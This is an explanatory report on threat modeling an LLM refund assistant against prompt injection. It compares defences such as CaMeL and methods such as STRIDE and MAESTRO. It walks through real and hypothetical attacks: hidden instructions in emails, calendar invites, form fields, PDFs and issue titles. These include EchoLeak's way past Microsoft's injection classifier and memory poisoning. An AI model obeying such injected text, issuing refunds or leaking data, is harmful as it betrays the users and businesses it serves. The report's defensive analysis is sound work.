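CaMeL blocks nearly all attacks in published tests, but it stops agents from finishing some ordinary tasks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks with planted injections. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, one attack in 963 succeeded, and the system completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks, depending on the subject. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but the system completed only 1.4% of the travel tasks.

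Later comparisons are less favorable to CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for the paper's own system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policies cut the number of tasks it completed to 18 of 48. Both research teams were proposing rivals to CaMeL, so they had little incentive to tune it well. Peters-Gill and colleagues were extending CaMeL, yet they found that even with no policies turned on, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

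Some tasks fail under this design for two main reasons. The privileged model has to write its program before any data arrives, so it can't adjust when a result is unexpected. The policies also forbid some data flows that ordinary tasks require, such as sending a message to an address found in an email. Asking the user to approve each exception would allow some of those tasks, though Willison worries that people who get too many requests start approving everything.

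The refund assistant might avoid much of this loss of tasks because its tickets are so alike. A programmer could write the sequence of steps once, making the assistant a workflow that doesn't need a model to plan each ticket. The loss is harder to avoid for assistants that take open-ended requests.

### Could the shop simply trust a newer model?

If newer models almost never follow injected instructions, these safeguards may be more trouble than they're worth. The evidence for that view has become much stronger. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. That result comes from Anthropic's system card, the document in which a provider publishes its tests of a model. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down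 from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Independent results support this. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each of their models without CaMeL. None succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, compared with 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1. A shop that upgraded from GPT-4.1 would very likely see fewer successful attacks.

It is much less clear that these rates would hold against a determined attacker in the shop's own application. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when attacks came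 directly through chat and higher ones when they came through outside content and tools, and the refund assistant gets its email through a tool.

Attackers also benefit from repeated attempts, and sending another email to the support address takes little effort. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. Some targets are evidently much harder to attack than others, so an assessor can't calculate the risk of a long campaign from a single-attempt rate.

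New models also don't always improve on every test. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's robustness score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded from the same system card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection. Both claims could be right, since the card covers several tests.

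An attack success rate of zero can also reflect the choice of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's result as immunity, noting that adaptive attackers had broken every frontier model included in large-scale tests. Ye and colleagues used fabricated reasoning to turn attacks that almost always failed into ones that usually worked. Even if Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

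In its threat model, the shop should therefore assume that anyone whose text reaches the context window can choose any tool call the application's code would accept, with any arguments. It should count a safeguard as a firm limit only if ordinary software enforces it using data the model can't change. It should include the model's resistance in its estimate of how often attacks will succeed, and state the model's version, the route of the attack and the number of attempts used to measure that resistance. If the shop switched to a cheaper model, it would have to redo that estimate, but the list of calls an attacker could cause would stay the same.

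## Drawing data flows and trust boundaries for an LLM application (from 2023)

If anyone whose text reaches the context window might choose the assistant's tool calls, the shop needs to know where outside text gets in and what the calls can reach. A data flow diagram shows both. In June 2023 GTKlondike, a security consultant, drew an early one for LLM applications in *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, with input from AI Village, an AI security group. OWASP had just started its list of LLM risks, and contributors were debating which behaviours were vulnerabilities and which were just how LLMs work. The diagram drew a trust boundary between the model and each of the three other elements: outside sources of text, the functions the model can call, and private data.

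### The refund assistant's diagram

The refund assistant has the same elements, and drawing them takes five steps.

1. Draw the outside parties: customers, anyone who has the support address, and the model, because another company runs it.
2. Draw the shop's own code, which assembles the context window, sends it to the model and runs the tool calls that come back.
3. Draw what the tools reach: the support mailbox, the help articles, the customer records (including orders) and the payment system.
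4. Draw an arrow for every movement of data that the code permits, even if a typical ticket never uses it.
5. Draw a boundary wherever an arrow joins parts that the shop trusts to different degrees.

```
     Customer                       Anyone who has the
        |   ^                        support address
      1 |   | 9                             | 2
 - - - -|- -|- - - - boundary A - - - - - - | - - - -
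        v   |            :                  v
   +-------------+       :         +------------------+
   |             |<------:--- 3 ---| Support mailbox  |
   |             |       :         +------------------+
   | Application |<------:--- 4 ---| Help articles    |
   |    code     |       :         +------------------+
   |             |<------:--- 5 ---| Customer records |
   |             |       :         +------------------+
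   |             |--- 8 -:-------->| Payment system   |
   +-------------+       :         +------------------+
        |   ^        boundary C
      6 |   | 7
 - - - -|- -|- - - - boundary B - - - - - - - - - - -
        v   |
   +-------------+
   |    Model    |
   +-------------+
```

Boundary A separates the shop from the public, boundary B separates the shop's code from the model, and boundary C separates that code from the systems that hold data and money. A tool call crosses B from the model and takes effect beyond C, so the application code between the two boundaries is the place to check the call's arguments.

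Arrow 3 carries emails from strangers, which is easy to miss because the mailbox belongs to the shop and the arrow seems to join two internal systems. To avoid this mistake, the analyst can record the least trusted person who could have influenced each arrow's contents.

| Arrow | What it carries | Least trusted influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer's ticket | Any customer |
| 2 and 3 | Emails to the support address | Anyone |
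| 4 | Passages from help articles | Whoever can edit the articles |
| 5 | Order and customer details | A customer, where the record includes text they typed |
| 6 | The context window | Anyone |
| 7 | An answer or a tool call | Anyone |
| 8 | A refund | Anyone |
| 9 | Replies and emails | Anyone |

Once an email has entered the context window, a stranger could influence every later arrow. A check that refuses refunds on other customers' orders would narrow the entry for arrow 8.

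### Whose authority each action uses

Hardy's compiler went wrong because it used its own permission to carry out a user's request. The data-flow arrows alone wouldn't show this, so the diagram needs a second layer that records whose authority each tool uses.

| Tool | Whom the call should serve | Authority it uses | What that authority allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | The customer with the ticket | The service account | Reading anyone's email to the shop |
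| `search_articles` | The customer with the ticket | The service account | Reading the help articles |
| `lookup_order` | The customer with the ticket | The service account | Reading all 40,000 customer records |
| `issue_refund` | The customer with the ticket | The shop's power to pay refunds | Refunding any order, within the tool's limits |
| `send_email` | The customer with the ticket | The shop's support address | Writing to people as the shop |

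Every tool except `search_articles` serves one customer but has far more authority than she does, and any of them could make the assistant a confused deputy. GTKlondike advises giving the model the same access as a typical user. David C favours a similar rule, that a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it reads. `lookup_order` could then return only the kettle customer's orders, but `issue_refund` would still need a policy check or an employee's approval.

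GTKlondike searched for such problems by applying STRIDE at each boundary and listing strengths and weaknesses on both sides. This produced seven vulnerabilities:

- Outsiders can override the system prompt.
- Users can change the model's settings.
- Users may submit private information to a third party.
- The model can't reliably withhold sensitive information it has been given.
- Outsiders can control the model's output, and so what the functions do.
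- Results from functions can flow straight back into the model.
- The model has no concept of authorization, so it may retrieve private data for anyone.

GTKlondike offered little against prompt injection itself beyond restricting what happens afterwards. The analysis began with written assumptions, which a reader can dispute. For example, it left out denial of service, as well as poisoned training data, the latter because GTKlondike wanted to see a real case first. The shop should write down its assumptions too, particularly about who can edit the help articles.

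### Where the model belongs

GTKlondike treats the model's output as untrusted because outsiders can influence it. Attacks can therefore cross the boundary between the public and the model in both directions. A user can attack the model, and a manipulated model can return output that harms a user, such as a script that runs in the user's browser.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, reaches the same view from classical security. It treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything runs it. Yet it also places the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the system prompt in the trusted computing base, the parts whose compromise would undermine the whole system's security.

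These positions are compatible because "trusted" in the second case means that the system depends on the component, whether or not the component is trustworthy. The shop depends on the provider to serve the model it promised, but it still shouldn't pay out based only on that model's output. The more the application code checks, the less the shop depends on the model, although it may still rely on the model to judge whether a photograph shows a cracked kettle.

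The symbol an analyst chooses for the model matters too, because STRIDE-per-element assigns different threats to each type of element. Nagaraja and Bahsi, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025), considered three options:

- As a data store, the model would get four categories, without spoofing or elevation of privilege.
- As a process, it gets all six.
- As an external entity, it gets only spoofing and repudiation.

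They drew the model as a process because their system ran a downloaded model on its own machines. They would have drawn it as an external entity if the system had called it through a provider's interface, as the refund assistant does. An analyst who mechanically followed the procedure for the refund assistant would ask whether someone could impersonate the model or steal the shop's access key, but not whether someone could manipulate the model.

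Nagaraja and Bahsi classified prompt injection as tampering and recorded it on both the flow from the user to the web application and the model. The second entry disappears with a hosted model. The shop's analyst should therefore look for tampering on arrows 6 and 7, and for elevation of privilege in the application code.

The work also grows quickly. Their diagram had five external entities, seven processes, four data stores, 33 data flows and eight trust boundaries, and the published paper analyses only one element of each type in detail. To keep the analysis manageable, they generally skipped components inside a boundary and focused on flows that crossed one. This is safe only if the boundaries are right. An analyst who drew a single boundary around the whole shop would skip arrow 3, which carries strangers' emails.

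### Layers, threat lists and attack paths

Some practitioners thought that agents needed more than an adapted STRIDE. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) called STRIDE a good starting point but argued that it neglected poisoned data, attacks on models, unpredictable decisions and interactions between agents. His framework, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, makes a similar argument about memory and planning. The examples here apply the seven layers to the refund assistant.

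1. Foundation models: the hosted model.
2. Data operations: the help articles and customer records.
3. Agent frameworks: the toolkit that connects the model to the tools.
4. Deployment and infrastructure: the servers that run the application.
5. Evaluation and observability: tests, logs and alerts.
6. Security and compliance: controls that cut across all the other layers.
7. Agent ecosystem: the customers and business systems that the assistant deals with.

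The analyst assigns the system's parts to layers, works through a list of threats for each, and then looks for attacks that cross layers. Risk ratings, mitigations and continuous monitoring follow. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open review in June, expands the seven layers to ten. The accompanying architecture paper, *AI Agents* (2026), groups the ten layers into three domains that roughly cover models and data, action, and governance. Analysts who cite a layer by number now also have to name the version.

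OWASP's guide to agentic threats and mitigations instead combines a list of threats with a reference architecture and example threat models. The first release, in February 2025, had 15 threats by Tech Jacks Solutions' count. In December OWASP (2025) revised the taxonomy to match its new Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The first three entries in that Top 10 could describe a single attack on the refund assistant. An email redirects the assistant (agent goal hijack), the assistant calls a tool in a way the shop didn't intend (tool misuse), and the call succeeds because the service account has too much access (identity and privilege abuse).

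Because a list of threats doesn't show how an attacker gets from one to the next, *SoK* includes five attack paths. Two fit the refund assistant. One starts with direct prompt injection and the other with indirect prompt injection, and both end in a harmful tool call. The other three involve the use of one tool to set up the use of another, poisoned documents stored in an index, and one agent misleading others.

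The survey also proposes a measure of how far an attacker is from doing damage, called privilege-escalation distance:

$$\mathrm{PED}=\min_{u\in U,\ \pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{dist}_G(u,\pi)$$

Here $G$ is a graph of the system's stages, $U$ is the set of untrusted inputs, $\Pi$ is the set of privileged actions, and the distance is the number of steps on the shortest path between them. A longer distance is supposed to mean more barriers.

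This number should be treated with care because it depends partly on how the analyst draws the diagram. In the refund assistant's diagram above, the distance from a ticket to a refund is two, because arrow 1 leads to the application code and arrow 8 leads out of it. If the analyst drew the code that builds the context window and the code that runs tool calls as separate processes, the path would have to go through the model and the distance would be four, though the shop's security would be the same. Adding a useless check as another stage would raise the distance to five. The measure could still help compare two designs that the same person drew in the same detail.

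Schneider, a security architect, built a method around attack paths and presented it at the TROOPERS security conference in 2026, in a talk called *Every Component Passed Review So How Did the Agent Exfiltrate Everything?*. The title refers to an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated in 2025. They sent an email with invisible instructions. When the recipient asked Copilot to summarise recent emails, it retrieved the hostile one and produced an image link with private text in its address. The recipient's browser then sent that text out by trying to load the image. Microsoft has since fixed the problem. As Schneider describes it, the email intake, retrieval, model call and connectors would each have passed review.

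His method sorts an agent's parts into five zones (inputs, planning, tool execution, memory, and messages between agents) and treats every hand-off between zones as a trust boundary. He considers a diagram without these boundaries to be only a component diagram. The analyst traces an attack from zone to zone, asking set questions at each crossing, such as whether text from a tool can act as an instruction or whether unchecked output can enter lasting memory. For important flows, the analyst then draws an attack tree, which breaks the attacker's goal into the steps needed to reach it.

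One of his examples is a customer service system with four agents. One agent talks to customers and another can move money, and the danger is that the first can pass instructions to the second. The refund assistant has no messages between agents, but only because a single agent both reads strangers' emails and pays refunds.

### One hostile email through STRIDE and MAESTRO

Suppose a man who bought a toaster from the shop emails the support address. His email includes an instruction to refund his order for $180, although the toaster works. The assistant reads the email while looking for the kettle customer's photograph, and the model calls `issue_refund` with the toaster buyer's order number.

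With STRIDE, the analyst follows the email along the arrows:

- Spoofing applies if he pretends to be an employee, but the attack doesn't require it.
- Tampering fits awkwardly. Nobody altered the email, which arrived exactly as he wrote it, but it changed the tool call on arrow 7.
- Repudiation applies if the log records only that the service account paid. The shop couldn't then tell which text had led to the refund.
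- Elevation of privilege fits best, because a person with no right to issue refunds has caused one.

Information disclosure and denial of service don't apply to this email. The analysis identifies the broken property (authorization), the place for a check (the application code) and a gap in the logs. However, an analyst who doesn't know about prompt injection might not think of it, because people don't usually associate the word "tampering" with a polite email. The analysis also splits the attack into separate entries under several elements, which someone then has to connect.

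In MAESTRO, the closest matches are "agent tool misuse" and "agent goal manipulation", both in Layer 7. These names describe the attack much better than STRIDE's categories do. The other layers also cover possibilities that the STRIDE analysis left out, such as someone tampering with the toolkit or hiding the refund from the monitoring system. But none of the about fifty threats in Huang's seven lists is called prompt injection. He discusses it separately under one type of conversational agent, as a way to bypass safety filters, and recommends input validation and more filters. An analyst who stopped there could miss the check on the refund call, which doesn't depend on spotting hostile text.

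Many of the other threats, such as manipulated agent marketplaces, don't apply to a shop's refund assistant. MAESTRO's layers also don't show which data flow crosses which trust boundary. In *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), the penetration testing firm Bishop Fox applies STRIDE and MAESTRO to a flight-booking agent and identifies actors and trust boundaries as the main difference between them. The firm recommends using both, but finds STRIDE sufficient when the agent only retrieves data as an ordinary program would.

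Analysts also disagree about where a threat belongs in MAESTRO. Huang puts tool misuse in Layer 7. Bishop Fox puts it under Layer 4 and an over-privileged agent under Layer 6, but later calls excessive permissions a Layer 4 issue. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (2026), Leath and Huang assign tool execution to Layer 3 in one passage and Layer 4 in another. This won't matter much if the shop uses the layers only as a reminder to look everywhere, but if it assigns each layer to a different team, each team could assume that another is checking the service account's excessive permissions.

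The shop would do best to draw the STRIDE diagram first, because it shows where each check goes, and then use OWASP's or MAESTRO's list to find threats it missed.

### How well these methods find threats

Evidence is limited, and little of it concerns LLM applications. The most direct study, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), applied three methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and attachments and produces market reports. The system had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities, but the study analysed only the parts that involved an LLM. It then compared the threats with OWASP's ten LLM risks, nine of which applied.

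| Method | How it works | Risks covered, out of nine | Found prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIaaS Framework | STRIDE-based threat lists for groups of assets | 3 | No |
| ADMIn | Lists of attacks on datasets, models and inputs | 4 | Yes |
| ThreatFinderAI | Software that draws on databases of AI threats | 4 | Yes |

All three missed the same five risks, including excessive agency, which means giving an LLM more power than its job requires. The refund assistant's service account is a clear example. The STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection in a system built to read outsiders' emails.

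Nagaraja and Bahsi did find prompt injection with STRIDE, after adding threats from OWASP and MITRE to their analysis. The result probably depends more on the threat list than on STRIDE's six categories. The result also comes from one system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which risks. All three methods date from 2024, and MAESTRO was not among them.

Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results and rated the methods. They gave ThreatFinderAI the highest scores on every measure, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". They hadn't used any of the methods themselves, so their ratings of the effort involved are guesses. They wanted templates, short training sessions and a connection to their ticketing system.

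Older experiments on ordinary software show how much results vary between analysts. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, gave 45 master's students training videos and asked them to analyse a home monitoring system, mostly in pairs. Teams using the first variant examined each element of the diagram, while those using the second examined each interaction. On average, 40% of the threats that teams listed with the first variant were correct, compared with 43% with the second. In the original experiment, with 110 students in larger teams, the figures were 62% and 58%. Neither study found a significant difference between the variants in the share of correct threats, but the original found one in recall, the proportion of real threats that a team identified.

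The differences between teams were much larger. In the replication, the number of correct threats ranged from none to ten, and one team listed 63 incorrect ones. Some of the errors were incomplete entries. Most of the students were new to the method, so experienced analysts would presumably do better. More worryingly for anyone modeling an agent, teams in both experiments found relatively few cases of elevation of privilege, the category that best fits the toaster email. Mbaka and Tuma didn't count the threats each team missed.

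A longer list of threats may contain no more usable entries than a shorter one. In an industrial case study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a team using STRIDE documented 27 threats and a team using a variant called eSTRIDE documented 13. Neither team listed any incorrect threats, but 15 of the STRIDE team's entries lacked enough detail to assess, leaving it with 12 usable threats to the eSTRIDE team's 13. One team per method is too few to establish which method is better, but the result is a good reason to ask for an attack scenario with every entry.

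Even the value of the diagram is uncertain. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite work by Mbaka and others that found written descriptions of the system and its threats sometimes more useful than data flow diagrams for checking whether an analysis was complete, so the shop should keep a written account of each arrow along with the drawing.

Automated tools are fast, but little evidence shows that they are accurate. Leath and Huang ran their own tool, TITO, on the code of a sample agent with five tools. In about three seconds, it identified 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. It traced user input through the model to tools that could run commands and change files without a permission check, which is the sort of path an assessor wants to see. Leath and Huang don't report how many threats it missed or how many were false alarms.

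Its most serious finding was that the agent sent its OpenAI access key to an outside address. Applications normally send their key to OpenAI with every request, so this looks like a false alarm unless the address belonged to someone else. Tests of LLMs as threat modelers can also be small. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested whether models could assign six named threats to STRIDE categories, which is much easier than finding threats in an unfamiliar system.

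### Can a fixed diagram describe an agent?

Leath and Huang raise a more basic objection. They argue that trust boundaries are relatively static in ordinary software, but in an agent the model's behaviour defines them while it runs, so a diagram drawn before launch could be wrong as soon as the first ticket arrives.

Data flow diagrams show which movements of data are possible, not the order in which they happen. The refund assistant's model can call its tools in any order, but it can't add a data flow that the application's code doesn't provide. The trust boundaries stay in the same places whatever the model outputs. Different tickets may cross different boundaries, and the analyst can account for this by assuming that an attacker chooses which ones.

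*SoK* suggests a formal version of this approach, in which a checker treats the model's outputs as nondeterministic choices. The checker considers every output the model might produce and tests whether the surrounding code could ever allow a forbidden action. The shop could use this method to show that no single refund exceeds $200 without predicting how the model will behave, but not to show that every refunded kettle was really cracked. Long tasks are also hard to check because the number of possible sequences grows very quickly.

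This approach is pessimistic, since it includes attacks that a good model would almost never carry out. That is acceptable for scoping, because the diagram is meant to show what an assessor should examine.

The objection is stronger for repetition and time. Arrow 8 looks the same whether the assistant issues one refund or sixty, and arrow 3 doesn't show that an email can sit in the mailbox for days before the assistant reads it. The analyst can write limits and storage times next to the arrows, then walk through a few complete attacks as Schneider does. The refund assistant has no tool that runs arbitrary commands. Such a tool may look like one arrow, but it leads to everything the machine can reach, so the analyst would have to draw those connections as well.

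Any diagram also goes out of date when developers change the system. TITO can compare the threat model before and after each code change and report only the new threats, so a developer who gave the refund assistant a sixth tool would see the threats it introduced before the change went live. This works as long as developers add new tools in the shop's own code. An agent that picks up tools while it runs can gain new data flows without a code change to trigger the comparison.

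## Listing every untrusted source that reaches the context window (from 2023)

One arrow in a data flow diagram can carry text from several people. For example, when the refund assistant looks up an order, the record may include a delivery note the customer typed at checkout, an employee's remark and a status message from the courier. The assessor therefore also needs a list of each kind of text that can reach the context window and everyone who can write it.

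The need for such a list became clear in February 2023. Until then, most people had assumed that an attacker would type into the model's chat window. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, instead put instructions in content that a model would retrieve while working for someone else. They called this indirect prompt injection and tried it on three targets:

- The first was a chat application they had built on OpenAI's models. It could search, open web pages, read and send email, read an address book and save notes. Every tool returned prepared content, so the tests touched no real systems.
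- Bing Chat was Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. A sidebar in the Edge browser let it read whatever page the user had open, so the researchers hid instructions in the page's HTML comments, which browsers don't display.
- GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. Here the instructions were in a comment inside a software package.

The injected instructions steered the models and in most cases kept working for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak but complied when similar text came from a web page, so Microsoft's filter evidently covered user messages but not web pages. In the home-made application, a hostile email got the model to forward it to everyone in the address book. Another injection got the model to save it as a note, and it took effect again after the researchers reset the model and asked it to read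 its notes. The attack on GitHub Copilot worked in small examples but much less well in larger programs.

These demonstrations used 2023 models and included no success rates, and some started from a model the researchers had already compromised. They are good evidence that the routes exist, but poor evidence of how often an attack would work today.

### Tracing text back to its writer

Greshake and colleagues grouped the routes for untrusted text by how it arrives. A model may retrieve it, an attacker may send it, or a user may paste it in without realising what it contains. This list is a useful reminder, but an application can have a route that no list includes, so it is safer to start at the code that assembles the context window and trace each input back to its source.

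1. Find every place where the code sends a request to the model, and list each piece of text, file or image that the request can contain.
2. Trace each piece back to its store, such as a mailbox, a database field or another program's output.
3. List everyone who can write to that store, including people without an account if a public form or address accepts their text.
4. If another system copies text into the store, repeat steps 2 and 3 for that system. Stop on reaching a person or text that is fixed in the code.
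5. Record whether anyone reviews the text before the model receives it, and how long it stays available.

Step 4 is easy to skip. If asked who can write to the order database, the shop's developers would probably name the website and the employees. They would mention the courier only if asked which other systems copy data into the database, and the courier's messages may include whatever a driver typed at the door.

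The entries should be specific. *AutoTrace* (2026), which describes an agent that checks software for vulnerabilities, assumes that an attacker controls the source code, comments, identifiers (variable and function names), macros, headers, repository layout and latest changes. A planner who lists only "source code" might filter comments but forget that a function's name can also read like an instruction.

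### Inputs that are easy to overlook

Even an honest user's input can contain text from an untrusted source. Greshake and colleagues cite an exploit in which a website added instructions to text that visitors copied and might then paste into ChatGPT.

Files can contain text that people can't see. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes giving two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, a PDF of an algebra quiz. The file included an extra problem that a teacher checking the printed quiz would not have seen, but that text-extraction software could read. Both assistants solved it, even though they had noticed something odd about the document. Images also belong on the list, since a model that accepts them may read words inside them.

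Attackers already use web pages in this way. The security firm Zscaler found live sites that contained hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

An outsider may have written the emails, calendar entries and shared documents in an employee's own account. A company's document collection can also contain text written by outsiders if employees save outside reports in it.

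Databases and tools return both fixed-format fields, such as order numbers, and free text, such as notes, which can contain anything. *Trident* (2026) therefore treats the free-text parts of any tool result as open to attack. Mellafe Zuvic assumes an attacker who "controls content, not code", and includes product descriptions and the output of earlier tool calls among the untrusted sources. Error messages belong on the list because they often include the input that caused the error. Tool descriptions and the labels that outside connectors supply also enter the context window.

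Stored memory makes it harder to tell where text came from. An agent may save a sentence from a web page and later retrieve it as one of its own notes. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a model can treat outside text that resembles an instruction as a command to save something. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security firm Forcepoint in which an agent stores hidden web text as a "fact" and uses it in unrelated tasks weeks later.

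Messages from other agents have a similar problem. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' demonstration with job applicants' details, the hostile text started in a database and reached the final agent in another agent's summary. The entry for a message between agents should therefore list everyone who can influence the sending agent.

### The refund assistant's inputs

Suppose the shop stores past tickets and order notes with the customer's record, so `lookup_order` returns them. Suppose also that employees write the help articles and sometimes quote customers' questions in them. Tracing the text in the context window back to its sources gives this list.

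| Source | Who can write it | Who reviews it first | How long it persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket body | Any customer | Nobody | Until the ticket closes, and afterwards as a past ticket |
| Emails to the support address | Anyone | Nobody, apart from an automatic spam filter | Until someone deletes them from the mailbox |
| Attachments | Any customer, or anyone by email | Nobody | As long as the ticket or email they came with |
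| Past tickets | The customer, employees and the assistant itself | An employee, if one handled the ticket | As long as the shop keeps the customer's record |
| Help articles | Employees, who sometimes quote customers | An editor, before publication | Until an employee changes the article |
| Customer-written order notes | Any customer, at checkout | Sometimes the employee who packs the order | As long as the shop keeps the order |
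| Error messages | Programmers at the shop and the payment company, plus anyone whose text the message quotes | Nobody | Until the ticket closes |

The last row shows a mistake in the shop's diagram, which has an arrow to the payment system but none coming back. `issue_refund` has to report whether the payment went through, so the analyst should add a return arrow.

The persistence column matters for testing because closing a ticket doesn't remove its text from the assistant's reach. An instruction that had no effect in March can return in June in a past ticket, perhaps after the shop has switched to a cheaper model. A past ticket also contains the assistant's replies, which may repeat part of a hostile email under the shop's name.

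Order notes are the row a planner is most likely to leave out. The customer who writes a note could usually put the same text in a ticket, so notes may not add a new attacker, but they do let an attacker bypass any filter that checks only tickets and emails. If the order is a gift, the attacker might be the buyer, while the person asking for help is the recipient.

### Four attacks from people outside the list of users

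An owner's list of an AI application's users will differ from a list of everyone who can write text the application reads. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, the attacker would have been missing from the list of users.

| Application | Channel | Authority misused | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant | An email from outside the company | Read access to an employee's mail, files and chats | An image that the browser loaded through an approved Microsoft service |
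| Google's Gemini assistants | A calendar invitation | Access to the user's calendar, mail, phone apps and home devices | A web address opened on the phone, or a video call |
| Salesforce Agentforce, a platform for business agents | The description field of a public sales enquiry form | Access to the company's customer database | A web domain that was still on an approved list after its registration had expired |
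| Cline, an AI coding tool | The title of an issue in its public code repository | Permission to run commands in the project's build system | Stolen credentials for publishing software as Cline |

The title of Schneider's talk refers to EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot. Only employees could use Copilot, so a list of its users would have left out the stranger who sent the email. Microsoft had evidently considered hostile email, because it ran a classifier meant to block injections. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the researchers got past the classifier by addressing the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Ravia, who leads the team that found the flaw, compares Copilot to a privileged program that an unprivileged one uses to reach protected data. Hardy called such a privileged program a confused deputy.

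The team reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) say the flaw was publicly disclosed on 11 June and report no evidence that attackers had used it. They recommend keeping outside emails separate from internal documents in the context window. Microsoft reportedly added options to limit Copilot's use of outside communications, which make it less able to answer questions that depend on them.

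An attacker needed little more than the victim's email address to target a Gemini user. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 attacks against their own accounts, using invitations, emails and shared documents. The hostile text took effect when the user asked an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up. Some attacks needed no channel for sending data out because the harm was physical, such as opening the windows in the user's home.

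Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, on a scale adapted from car security. The scores are their own judgement, but their demonstrations don't depend on the scores. The researchers told Google in February 2025, and Google responded by requiring more confirmations for sensitive actions, handling web addresses more strictly and adding classifiers to detect injections.

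In ForcedLeak, the Salesforce attack, a stranger filled in a company's enquiry form, the form saved the text in the customer database, and nothing happened until an employee asked the agent about that enquiry. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma Security found the flaw and told Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and that it affected any organisation that used Agentforce with these forms switched on. Salesforce patched it.

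In 2026, attackers could again use a public enquiry form to manipulate Agentforce, this time sending data out by email, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). A similar flaw let text in a SharePoint form trigger a Microsoft Copilot agent's actions. Capsule Security found both flaws, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), and both companies have issued patches. An owner who had recorded only the expired domain after ForcedLeak would have had no reason to test the form again.

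Cline is the only one of the four in which someone did real damage. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an agent to sort incoming GitHub issues (problem reports). Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the workflow put its title straight into the agent's prompt. *Clinejection*, by the researcher adnanthekhan, shows how an attacker could use the title to reach the project's nightly release job, whose credentials could also publish the main product.

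He reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and got no substantive answer until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent and replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong token. On 17 February an unknown person used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours, though not every download means an affected machine. Cline said it had found no evidence of exposed user data and that OpenClaw was not malicious, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

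It is less certain how the intruder got the token. adnanthekhan found signs that someone had tampered with Cline's build system around the start of February. He called the issue agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm it at the time.

### Can anyone sort sources into trusted and untrusted?

The email, the invitation and the sales enquiry all reached the model from systems that the victims would have regarded as their own, which is a problem for any threat model that sorts sources by where they are stored. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, for instance, would treat web pages, uploaded documents and emails as hostile, unlike vetted collections with access controls. But access controls determine who may save a document, and that person may not have written all of it. When one of the shop's employees pastes a customer's question into a help article, the article passes every access check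 and still contains an outsider's text.

Vetting would help if the editor knew what to look for. An editor who reads a help article for accuracy might leave in a quoted instruction because it is obviously the customer's words, but a model may not be able to tell whose words they are. The shop could require authors to keep quotations in a separate field, but that would work only for new articles.

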